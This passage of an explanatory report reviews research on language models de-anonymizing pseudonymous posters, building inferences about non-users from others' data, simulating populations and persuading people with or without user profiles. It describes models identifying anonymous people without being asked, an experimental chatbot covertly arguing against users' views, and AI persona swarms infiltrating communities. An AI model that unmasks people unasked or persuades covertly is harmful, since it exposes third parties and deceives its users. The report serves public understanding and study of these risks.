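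In the main test, the researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the threshold so that 99% of the reported matches were correct. At that precision, a version of the Netflix method, adapted to facts such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1% of the people. Searching by embeddings found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. Another test in the same paper, with the same number of candidates, gave 33.0%, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. The improvement is very large in either case, and most of it came from having a model read the shortlist closely.

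The system did far worse when it had less information. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one forum into two profiles per user, one from the largest forum and one from the smaller ones. The system had to match the profiles and was given only the films mentioned, with estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision it found 2.8% of the matches, while the older method found none. At 90% precision it found 3.1% of the matches for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The sister in Leeds would be much harder to identify if she had posted only occasionally and only about films.

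### Easy targets and absent ones

The 338 Hacker News users had published links to their own LinkedIn pages, so they had no reason to hide where they worked or what they had built. Even with the links removed, their posts are unlike those of someone who was careful from the start. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures are probably too high for this reason. They argue that precision should carry over better to the average person, because a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about that person than about the people they tested.

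That argument depends on how many of the people sought are in the candidate set. In the LinkedIn test, all of them were. Suppose the system looks for 1,000 such people and matches 450 correctly and five incorrectly, for a precision of 99%. Now suppose it looks for 100,000 LinkedIn users, of whom only 1,000 have a Hacker News account. It again matches 450 of those 1,000 correctly and five incorrectly. But if it also proposes a match for 1% of the 99,000 people who have no account, it adds 990 wrong matches. Precision drops to 450/1,445, or 31%, although the system is no worse at comparing profiles.

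The person being sought may not be in the data. Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method to give no answer when nothing matched well. Lermen and colleagues tested their own system on this problem with Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile, a year apart, and added 5,000 people who had no matching profile. They estimate that even if only one in 10,000 of the people sought had a match, the system could use a higher threshold and still find about 9% of those who did, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

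The test was too small to support that last claim. To reach 90% precision under those conditions, the system could propose a match for no more than about one absent person in a million. Even if it made no mistakes on 5,000 absent people, its real error rate could easily be hundreds of times higher than one in a million. The system may well work when a fair share of the people sought are present, but the evidence does not rule out that most of the names it proposes would be wrong when almost none are.

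In the LinkedIn test, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced recall at 90% precision only from 68% to 55%. Extending the trend gives 45% for a million candidates, though nobody has tested that.

### Later tests in 2026

Other teams have since reached broadly similar results using different methods. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents and a pool of 1,000 subscribers. Given only two slightly wrong ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model.

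The researchers also gave an agent 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, and it identified 10 people whose identities they could confirm from public records. They had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million because they contained repeated searches for the same places, jobs or interests, so the result is weak evidence about typical histories. The agent also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked. Those conversations came from at most 12 people, all known to the researchers, who could therefore confirm the answer.

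In one of their experiments, the researchers gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with a single person in both, and asked an ordinary business question about the data. Without being asked, Claude 4.5 identified the anonymous person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in no more than 25%. A user could learn the identity of a colleague in anonymous data this way without looking for it.

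In *AgentDoxx*, an October test that also had known answers, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Averaged over all the combinations, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research topic and publications are easy to look up and rarely fit anyone else, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

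All 822 people had web pages about themselves, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate for the general population. They also ran a smaller model on all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews. It named the same person often enough to pass repeated checks for only 43 interviews (3.4%), and no one can be sure those matches are right. A stronger model might find more, but the risk for an ordinary person in a redacted interview is probably closer to 3.4% than to 47%.

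### Does a lower price change anything?

Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator would recognize the same signals as a language model, and that the models mainly make the work cheaper. A skeptic could reply that the danger is therefore old, because a pseudonym never kept anyone safe from a determined enemy.

Few people have an enemy willing to spend days identifying them. Suppose a company wants to know who is behind 1,000 anonymous accounts that criticize it. If an investigator needs three hours for each and charges $50 an hour, the job costs $150,000 and takes one person about a year and a half. The company would probably pay to identify only the two or three most damaging accounts, so the cost would protect the rest without any effort on their part. With an AI system that costs $1 to $4 an account, the company could try to identify all 1,000 for at most $4,000. A government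 searching a whole population for some trait would save even more.

Errors limit the savings, because at 90% precision one name in ten is wrong, and checking each name takes human time. The risk of an embarrassing false accusation should restrain a newspaper or a court, but it would not stop a harasser or a company that quietly rejects job applicants without having to explain why.

The claim that models only match a good investigator may also be going out of date. In Wen and Li's test, three models named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews from training alone, without searching the web. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft. With memory turned off, it named her from that passage, and again from a school progress report and a college application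 essay she had written 15 years earlier, which few human investigators could do.

Piper has published a lot under her own name, and the model failed to identify friends of hers who had not. Sometimes it named another member of the same circle instead, which suggests it had picked up habits of speech the friends share. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers repeated the test successfully, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may have seen in training. These are anecdotes about professional writers, but they suggest that people with a lot of signed writing online can no longer rely on a pseudonym to hide their identity if they write the same way under it.

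### Hiding the clues

The usual way to anonymize a text is to mask names, places and dates. This would do little to hide the sister in Leeds, because her job, choir and twins would still be in the text. Wen and Li tried masking on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the right person in 85% of them. Replacing the telling details with false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it also made the interviews untrue. Some models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and named the right person anyway.

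A more careful method is to have a language model rewrite only the risky passages. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) first had an agent with web search find the details that could identify a person. Another model then made those details vaguer, so "a veterinary nurse in Leeds" might become "someone who works with animals". They tested this on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had traced to one person or a small group. Agents could still identify 26 to 40 of them after ordinary masking, depending on the model, but between none and seven after the rewriting.

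The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher might want, compared with 96% after masking. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee reduced identifications to zero at its strictest setting, but left none of that information intact. The rewriting has no such guarantee, and a better model might undo it. It also requires showing the original text to a language model. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model that can do the rewriting locally, so the text does not have to go to an outside company.

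None of this helps with posts that other people have already copied. For those, the remaining option is to stop the models from identifying anyone. Ko and colleagues found that an instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude 4.5's unprompted identifications from 77% to 7% and only slightly worsened its performance on the ordinary task. When a user asked about a particular person, however, the same instruction lowered the model's task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45.

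A similar instruction lowered the average success rate in Wen and Li's test to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, so anyone who could read the search records could see the name. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect such requests, because each stage looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's test were open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without any privacy instruction.

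## What can be learned about relationships, non-users and groups?

A person who rewrites every risky line in her own posts still appears in other people's emails, calendars and address books. When the owners of these records let an AI assistant read them, nobody asks permission from the other people who appear there. Some of them are non-users, people who don't use the assistant themselves but are recorded by it because someone else does.

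In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) call this problem interdependent privacy and trace it to two sources. Some records, such as group photos, describe several people. Others describe one person but reveal something about another because the two are alike. Friends tend to resemble one another. Relatives share genes, so a DNA testing company can learn something about a man from his sister's test even if he never took one.

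Agreeing to share a record also doesn't mean agreeing to every conclusion software might draw from it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent read a shared calendar. That permission does not cover guesses about another participant's emotional state.

### Five users and a sixth person

Suppose the sister in Leeds has never used an AI assistant, but five people around her use the same one. Her colleague at the veterinary practice has a calendar entry for covering her shift every other Tuesday. A friend from the choir has agreed by message to drive her to the hospital on those mornings. Her mother has asked the assistant for recipes for someone who can't keep food down. A neighbor has a reminder to collect the twins from school on the same days and keep them until seven. Her brother has an email from her asking him to repay the loan soon because her pay is about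 to drop.

The company could work out that she is having chemotherapy even if nobody has written it down. Suppose one in 500 women her age is having it at any given time, so the odds start at about 1 to 500. If regular absences like hers are 20 times as common among these patients as among other women, the odds rise to 20 to 500, a probability of about 4%. If the lifts to the hospital are ten times as common among patients, the probability rises to 29%. If the recipes are also ten times as common, it rises to 80%. These ratios are guesses too, and the clues may overlap.

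The other two records show that she is short of money and that her house is probably empty every other Tuesday afternoon. The company could therefore know more about her than her brother does, since he has seen only a demand for repayment.

No assistant could do this from one user's data. Someone would have to pool the five accounts, which is harder if the system isolates each user's data, as Meta says Muse does. But anyone who could see all five accounts could easily link them, because her phone number is in all five address books and an agent like Muse would already have a page on her.

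### Shadow profiles

Researchers studied this problem on social networks long before AI assistants existed. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) describes how a network could build a "full shadow profile" of someone without an account. Users upload their contact lists, the company finds the email addresses that match no account, and it infers each non-user's age, sex or home from the users who list that address.

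Even friendships between two people who are not on a social network can be predictable from its members' data. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) used the Facebook friendships of students at five US universities and treated some of the students as non-members. They trained a program to predict which pairs of non-members were friends, using clues such as how many members knew both and whether those members knew one another. A program trained on four universities could also distinguish friends from strangers at the fifth. Accuracy generally rose with the share of students who were members and the share of members who uploaded their address books. The test covered only pairs with at least one member as a common friend.

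David Garcia then looked for the same effect in the history of real networks. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), he used data from people who had joined Friendster, a network that had since shut down, to predict facts about those who had not yet joined. He could partly predict their sexual orientation and relationship status. The predictions improved faster when both the size of the network and users' tendency to share contact lists increased.

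Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) later measured the effect on Twitter in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*. They sampled 1,017 users and worked out where 630 of them lived. For each user, they considered only contacts who had joined earlier and used Twitter's phone app, which they took as a sign of having shared an address book. They guessed that the user lived in the city where most of these contacts lived. The guess was right 32% of the time, and the median error was 68.7 kilometers, compared with 6,308.9 kilometers for guesses based on random users.

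That baseline is easy to beat because random users come from all over the world, and getting the country right would remove most of the error. An advertiser could use such a guess to choose a region, but it is too imprecise to lead a stalker to a house. The researchers also had no actual contact lists, so they used later conversations on Twitter as a substitute. Garcia cautioned, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, that his results show what platforms could do, not that they build such profiles.

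### Predicting someone from their friends' words

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) asked how much of a person's future writing can be predicted from friends' posts alone. They collected about 31 million Twitter posts from 927 people and the 15 contacts each person mentioned most.

Their measure was the entropy rate, h, the average uncertainty about a person's next word in bits. An uncertainty of h bits is equivalent to choosing among 2^h equally likely words. A typical person in the data had an h of about 6.6, or 97 words, out of a vocabulary of about 5,000. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a ceiling, Π, on how often any method could guess the next word correctly:

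h = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(V − 1)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and H(Π) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. If h is 6.6 and V is 5,000, Π is about 54%, close to the average of 53% the researchers found.

They then replaced each person's earlier posts with those of the person's contacts. One contact was usually a poor substitute, but eight or nine together predicted the person about as well as the person's own posts did. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of contacts gave a maximum accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 64.0% when the person's own posts were included. Contacts' posts alone could therefore provide about 95% of the possible accuracy, which is the study's best-known result.

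That figure is less alarming than it sounds. When the researchers swapped in other people's contacts, the ceiling was still 51.2%, which is 80% of 64.0%. Much of the predictability therefore comes from ordinary English and the day's news, and real friends add about ten percentage points. The ceiling also assumes an ideal method that nobody has built, and it applies to predicting a person's next word, which may not reveal anything about their health or politics. All 927 people were active on Twitter, so some of their contacts' posts were replies to them. Friends' posts would contain less information about someone who never joined. Even so, friends' posts carry information about a person that deleting an account doesn't remove.

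### What language models find on a phone

Inferring much about an absent person from a social network takes data from many users, but a language model can learn a good deal from one phone. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that sent part of a phone's contents to two open models and asked for sensitive inferences about the owner. The 465 American participants shared their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, and each received five inferences.

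Many of these concerned other people. About 24% referred to "you or someone close to you", 10% to family or a relationship and 2% to a child. One drew on a calendar entry that gave a person's name followed by "Ultrasound". The app also read the company field in contact lists, because people often use it to note how they met someone, for example on the dating app Tinder.

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. Those ratings may overstate the system's accuracy, because most people know somebody who fits a statement about "you or someone close to you". Among the errors, 11.9% were true of someone else, as when one participant replied that her husband had a fairly high income but she did not. That difference would matter little to an advertiser selling to the household. The study asked only the phones' owners, so their relatives and friends could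 not correct anything. However, the models were older ones with about three minutes for each phone, and a company could devote much more to the task.

Research on protecting these people is thin. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and counted 123 instances of other people becoming involved with someone's assistant. Only eight concerned people who merely appear in a user's messages, files or calendar. These studies include *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (Kim and Lee, 2026), on agents that combine scattered traces of a user's friends to infer sensitive information about them. Across all the situations in the review, researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of 118 risks.

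An assistant might protect non-users if it could recognize them. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models from 2024 on 97 invented scenarios, such as a request to share meeting notes. Six models recognized more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but the right answer was always yes, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Naming the other people affected was a better test, and seven models scored below 74% on it. Newer models may well do better.

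Protecting people's privacy can also require an assistant to know more about them. *EP-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory system that gives each contact a privacy level, separates work from private life, and discloses less to contacts the user trusts less. It can also infer exceptions from past conversations. For example, to keep a woman's illness from her brother, their mother's assistant would have to record that he must not be told.

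### From profiles to a map

A map of relationships shows facts that separate profiles would not. For example, a clerk might know everyone in two teams of ten people who, apart from her, know only their own teammates. Her profile might be unremarkable, but she is the only connection between the 100 pairs of people from different teams. Network researchers call this betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other people run through one person. A union organizer would ask her to pass on news of a meeting, and a manager who wanted to stop the meeting would transfer her.

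Software can sometimes detect a relationship without the content of any messages. *ComBodied Agents* notes that the timing and length of contacts can expose a sensitive relationship. Software can also predict unrecorded relationships from recorded ones. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* lists uses of this technique, from shopping recommendations to finding hidden connections between criminals. A wrong prediction could put an innocent acquaintance under suspicion.

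Establishing who influences whom is harder. If a nurse starts complaining about the rota a week after her friend does, the friend may have persuaded her, or the same new rota may have annoyed both. A map based only on observation usually can't separate these explanations. Someone who can send messages to one person and watch the other can test which is right, which gives the operator of an assistant or a social network an advantage over an outside researcher.

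Zachary found the split in the karate club by watching its members for two years. Language models could extract similar material from a group's messages in minutes, along with the reasons for the quarrel and the words each side uses about the other. It is unclear whether they could predict a future split as well as his method reconstructed a past one, and the results from simulated groups so far are a reason for caution.

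### Simulating a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the model matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

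The 85% is the simulations' rate of matching participants' answers divided by the rate at which participants repeat their own answers, though people often read it as the share of answers the model got right. If participants give the same answer twice on 80% of questions, a simulation with a score of 85% matches 68% of their answers. In the study's first version, simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political ideology scored 71%, which by the same arithmetic is 57% of answers. Two hours of conversation therefore added roughly 11 correct answers in every hundred, which is a real gain, but many of the answers about any one person would still be wrong.

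Centaur predicts people's choices in psychology experiments rather than their opinions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made by tuning an open model from Meta on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Given a description of a task and a person's earlier choices in it, Centaur predicts the next one. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than psychologists' specialized models did. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that it can also behave in ways no human does, for instance by recalling 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Laboratory tasks such as gambles also differ greatly from decisions such as a strike vote.

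Other systems simulate populations without copying particular people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports on a model that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. In the table, the error is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and real shares for each answer. An error of five points means 5% of respondents would have to change their answers for the predicted and real shares to match.

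| Method | Direction of group differences right | Error, familiar surveys | Error, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European population model | 84.3% | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | – | 3.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.9% | – | 3.3 points |
| Statistical model using demographics | 76.8% | 5.1 points | – |
| Same national figure for every group | – | 5.6 points | – |

The most useful comparison is the last row, which assumes that every group answers like the whole country and has an error of 5.6 points. The population model improves on this by only about one point. It is better at predicting which way groups differ, where random guessing would score 50%. On new questions, two general-purpose Claude models did better than the population model without special training. The paper also cites earlier work in which simulated respondents gave distorted ranges of opinion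 and exaggerated effects.

Adding more simulated people won't fix such distortions. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas, each with 36 facts about a household. Using more personas reduces random noise, but if a language model underestimates how much rural voters distrust a policy, it will make the same mistake for every rural persona.

### An average, a person and an event

Suppose a company simulates its workforce before a union vote and expects 52% to vote yes. An error of 4.5 points would be small for market research, but here it could mean predicting the wrong result. Even if the 52% were exactly right, an employer who assumed that any given worker would vote yes, and punished them for it, would be wrong almost half the time.

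Events that depend on people watching one another are even harder to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. The first will riot alone, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person is replaced by someone who will join only once two others are rioting, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds would look almost identical in a survey.

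Simulations built from separate interviews will miss this unless they also model who watches whom. A map of relationships could help with that, but it would have to be extremely accurate, because the outcome depended on one person. Granovetter's crowd also suggests that someone who wants to cause or prevent an event might not need to forecast it, because finding the second person to act would be enough.

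### Finding common ground, or the opposite

An AI system can use knowledge about a group to help its members find agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a mediator that Google DeepMind researchers built. Members of a small group write their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several joint statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. Members then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it.

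In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterward. The margin is modest, but a machine could serve thousands of groups at once. X's Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts, applies a related idea at a much larger scale. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so it has to keep an estimate of each rater's viewpoint.

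Someone who can predict what a group would agree on can also predict what would divide it. For example, a model might predict that four neighbors arguing about parking would give a permit scheme 7, 7, 6 and 6 out of 10, and a ban on visitors' cars 9, 9, 1 and 1. A mediator would propose the permits, but someone who wanted the neighbors to fall out would campaign for the ban and use the same scores to decide whom to recruit to each side.

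Mediating within a group requires somewhat different knowledge from splitting it. A mediator can work with opinions that people have openly offered on one issue, and can delete them when the meeting ends. Someone trying to split a lasting group would also want to know about its friendships, old grievances and private channels, and to keep that knowledge. A mediation service that asked for access to everyone's messages would collect much more than the Habermas Machine's method requires.

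### Campaigns aimed at groups

The best-known case of friends' data being used in politics involves Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on US campaigns. It obtained data from a Facebook app that collected information about people who took a survey and, as Hussain and colleagues note, about their friends, who had never agreed to this. Facebook estimated that about 270,000 people had installed the app and that up to 87 million were affected, which would be more than 300 for each person who installed it. The effect on voters is much less well documented than the scale of the collection, and the UK's data protection regulator later concluded that the firm had mostly used common commercial methods.

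Setting groups against each other along an existing divide takes far less information. In May 2016 a Russian organization, the Internet Research Agency, ran one Facebook page for Texan nationalists and another for Muslims, and used them to call opposing rallies at the same Islamic center in Houston. The advertising cost about $200 in this case, which the US Senate's intelligence committee documented. The organizers needed to know that the two groups existed, but not who their members' friends were.

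In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and a system for producing tailored propaganda with AI. GoLaxy denied the account. The documents are evidence that the company was assembling such profiles, but much weaker evidence that using them changed anyone's mind.

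*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a more capable campaign might use many AI personas to map a community, join it under invented identities, test messages and adjust them to each member's reactions. This is a forecast based on abilities that researchers have mostly shown separately, and the three cases above fall well short of it. Such a campaign would also have to persuade the people it found.

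## Does knowing a person make AI better at influencing them?

Many people assume that a detailed user model makes it much easier to change what someone thinks or does. People differ in what persuades them, a user model records some of those differences, and a language model can write a separate message for each person at almost no cost. Cambridge Analytica sold political campaigns an early version of this idea.

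Researchers comparing tailored messages with general ones have found results ranging from a large gain in persuasion to a loss. For example, a charity that wants a man to give £20 to a children's hospital could tell him what the hospital does with the money. If it had his AI assistant's notes on him, it could tailor the appeal by writing about twins the age of his nieces, in the blunt style he prefers, on the day he gets paid.

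### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for targeting comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers choose people by what they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database that linked millions of users' likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers showed women in both groups ads for a beauty retailer, some written for introverts and some for extraverts.

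The ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. People who saw an ad matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one. Matched ads led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people and mismatched ads to about 10, so matching produced one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 people. That difference would still matter to the retailer, because each sale cost about £8 in advertising with matched ads and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

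Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones may also exaggerate the benefit of matching. If a mismatched ad puts people off, a plain ad shown to everyone might do nearly as well as a matched one. A second campaign, for a crossword app, had the same weakness. Only the third, for a mobile game, compared a tailored ad with the company's standard one. Of the people reached, 0.37% installed the game after the tailored ad and 0.32% after the standard one. Facebook's software also decided which members of each audience saw an ad, so the groups may have differed in ways other than personality. However, the researchers knew only one Facebook like for each person, and expect a fuller profile to work better.

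People had to write those ads, but for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues used ChatGPT, with one-line instructions such as to write an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Extraverts and people open to new experiences each preferred the ads written for them. Matching ads to agreeableness made no difference, and matching exercise messages to people's motivation had no clear effect.

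Most of these tests asked participants to compare or rate several messages, which measures taste more than influence. In a stricter test, each person saw only one iPhone ad and one political speech. Matching still raised their ratings, but it had no clear effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied on ratings, and found that people judged real political ads more persuasive if the ads suited their personality. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that people still preferred these ads after a warning.

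### Six facts and a debate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured whether 900 people changed their minds after debating either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

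When GPT-4 had facts about the participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked those facts. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that in pairs where one opponent was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64% of the time. When GPT-4 lacked the facts too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

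This is the best evidence so far that personalization helps an AI in conversation, but it is fragile. The 81% figure could plausibly be as low as 26% or as high as 161%. If the facts made no difference, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 with and without them would still appear about one time in 25. GPT-4 was also told to use the facts "astutely", so its instructions changed along with its information. The advantage was no longer clear on topics people felt strongly about. An analysis of the debates found almost no difference in style between GPT-4's personalized and general arguments, so it is hard to tell how the model used the facts.

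### 0.43 points out of 100

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found a much smaller effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

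The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the argument. The simplest was to show the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. The second was to train models on conversations that included this material and nine facts about the participant, such as age, ideology and party. In the third, a separate model used the same data to choose, from several draft replies, the one it predicted would persuade that participant most. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

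Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as possible, more than five times the gain from personalization. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the gain from personalization was roughly equal to the difference associated with one and a half more claims. When the model was told to supply information, a conversation moved opinion by 10.6 points. In a follow-up with one of the models, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

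These results are reassuring about user models but not about AI persuasion in general, because a system that knows nothing about its audience can still change opinions. The methods that made the AI systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

An average shift of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43 points, or that one person in 100 moved by 43 points and the rest didn't move. The average doesn't show what percentage of people changed their minds, or how many went from opposing a policy to supporting it. If a message moves everyone by five points, voters who started at 48 on the scale cross the midpoint to 53, while those who started at 20 are still firmly opposed at 25. The same average shift could therefore decide a close vote or have no effect on it.

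### Donations, a flood barrier and expert rivals

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured persuasion through donations, which cost participants a little money, unlike changing a survey answer. Participants read posts for six cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were general, and some suited a person with the opposite characteristics.

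In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than general ones, while posts aimed at the wrong person did worse. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the second used new human-written ones. The benefit therefore seems small enough to show up in one sample and not in another. The poor results of posts aimed at the wrong person also support the suspicion that mismatched ads made the matched ones look better in the Facebook campaigns.

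Tailoring can even backfire. For *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang told 407 people about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, where experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. An assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but it told some people it would explain them in terms of their work, studies or hobbies. For some it added praise and emojis.

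The plain, neutral assistant did the most to lower people's confidence in the experts. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant that used both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. The tailoring was announced openly, which may have sounded like a sales technique, so a subtler system might avoid the loss. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

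Yazan and colleagues also describe a political experiment in which Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in effectiveness between a personalized chatbot and an untailored one. Personalization had looked like the most effective strategy in earlier experiments in the series, but every participant in those had talked with a personalized chatbot.

AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans, mainly because it supplies more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It was also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising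 real donations for Save the Children.

When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This suggests that much of its advantage came from delivering more information in the same time, which requires knowledge of the subject but little knowledge of the listener. All the conversations took place in writing, which gave the AI a speed advantage it would not have over a canvasser talking to someone on a doorstep.

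### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had agreed to read a message or discuss an issue. An assistant in daily use first needs an opportunity to influence the user. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. Participants who already used AI brought a summary of their preferences from their old assistant so that the new one would feel familiar.

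After four weeks of ordinary chatbot use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It did not reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

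The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favor. By that measure, eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

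The points here are shares of people, unlike the 0.43 in the larger study. The open conversation moved the average attitude by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's range. Reading that 12% as the share of people converted would give a figure well below the 21 points that the researchers estimated for the vote.

The covert campaign had a weak effect partly because the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw the argument. When the chatbot did raise it, the relevant passages had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among users who saw the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. Users whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave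 it few, but their opinions moved no further.

Users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would probably also lose more users.

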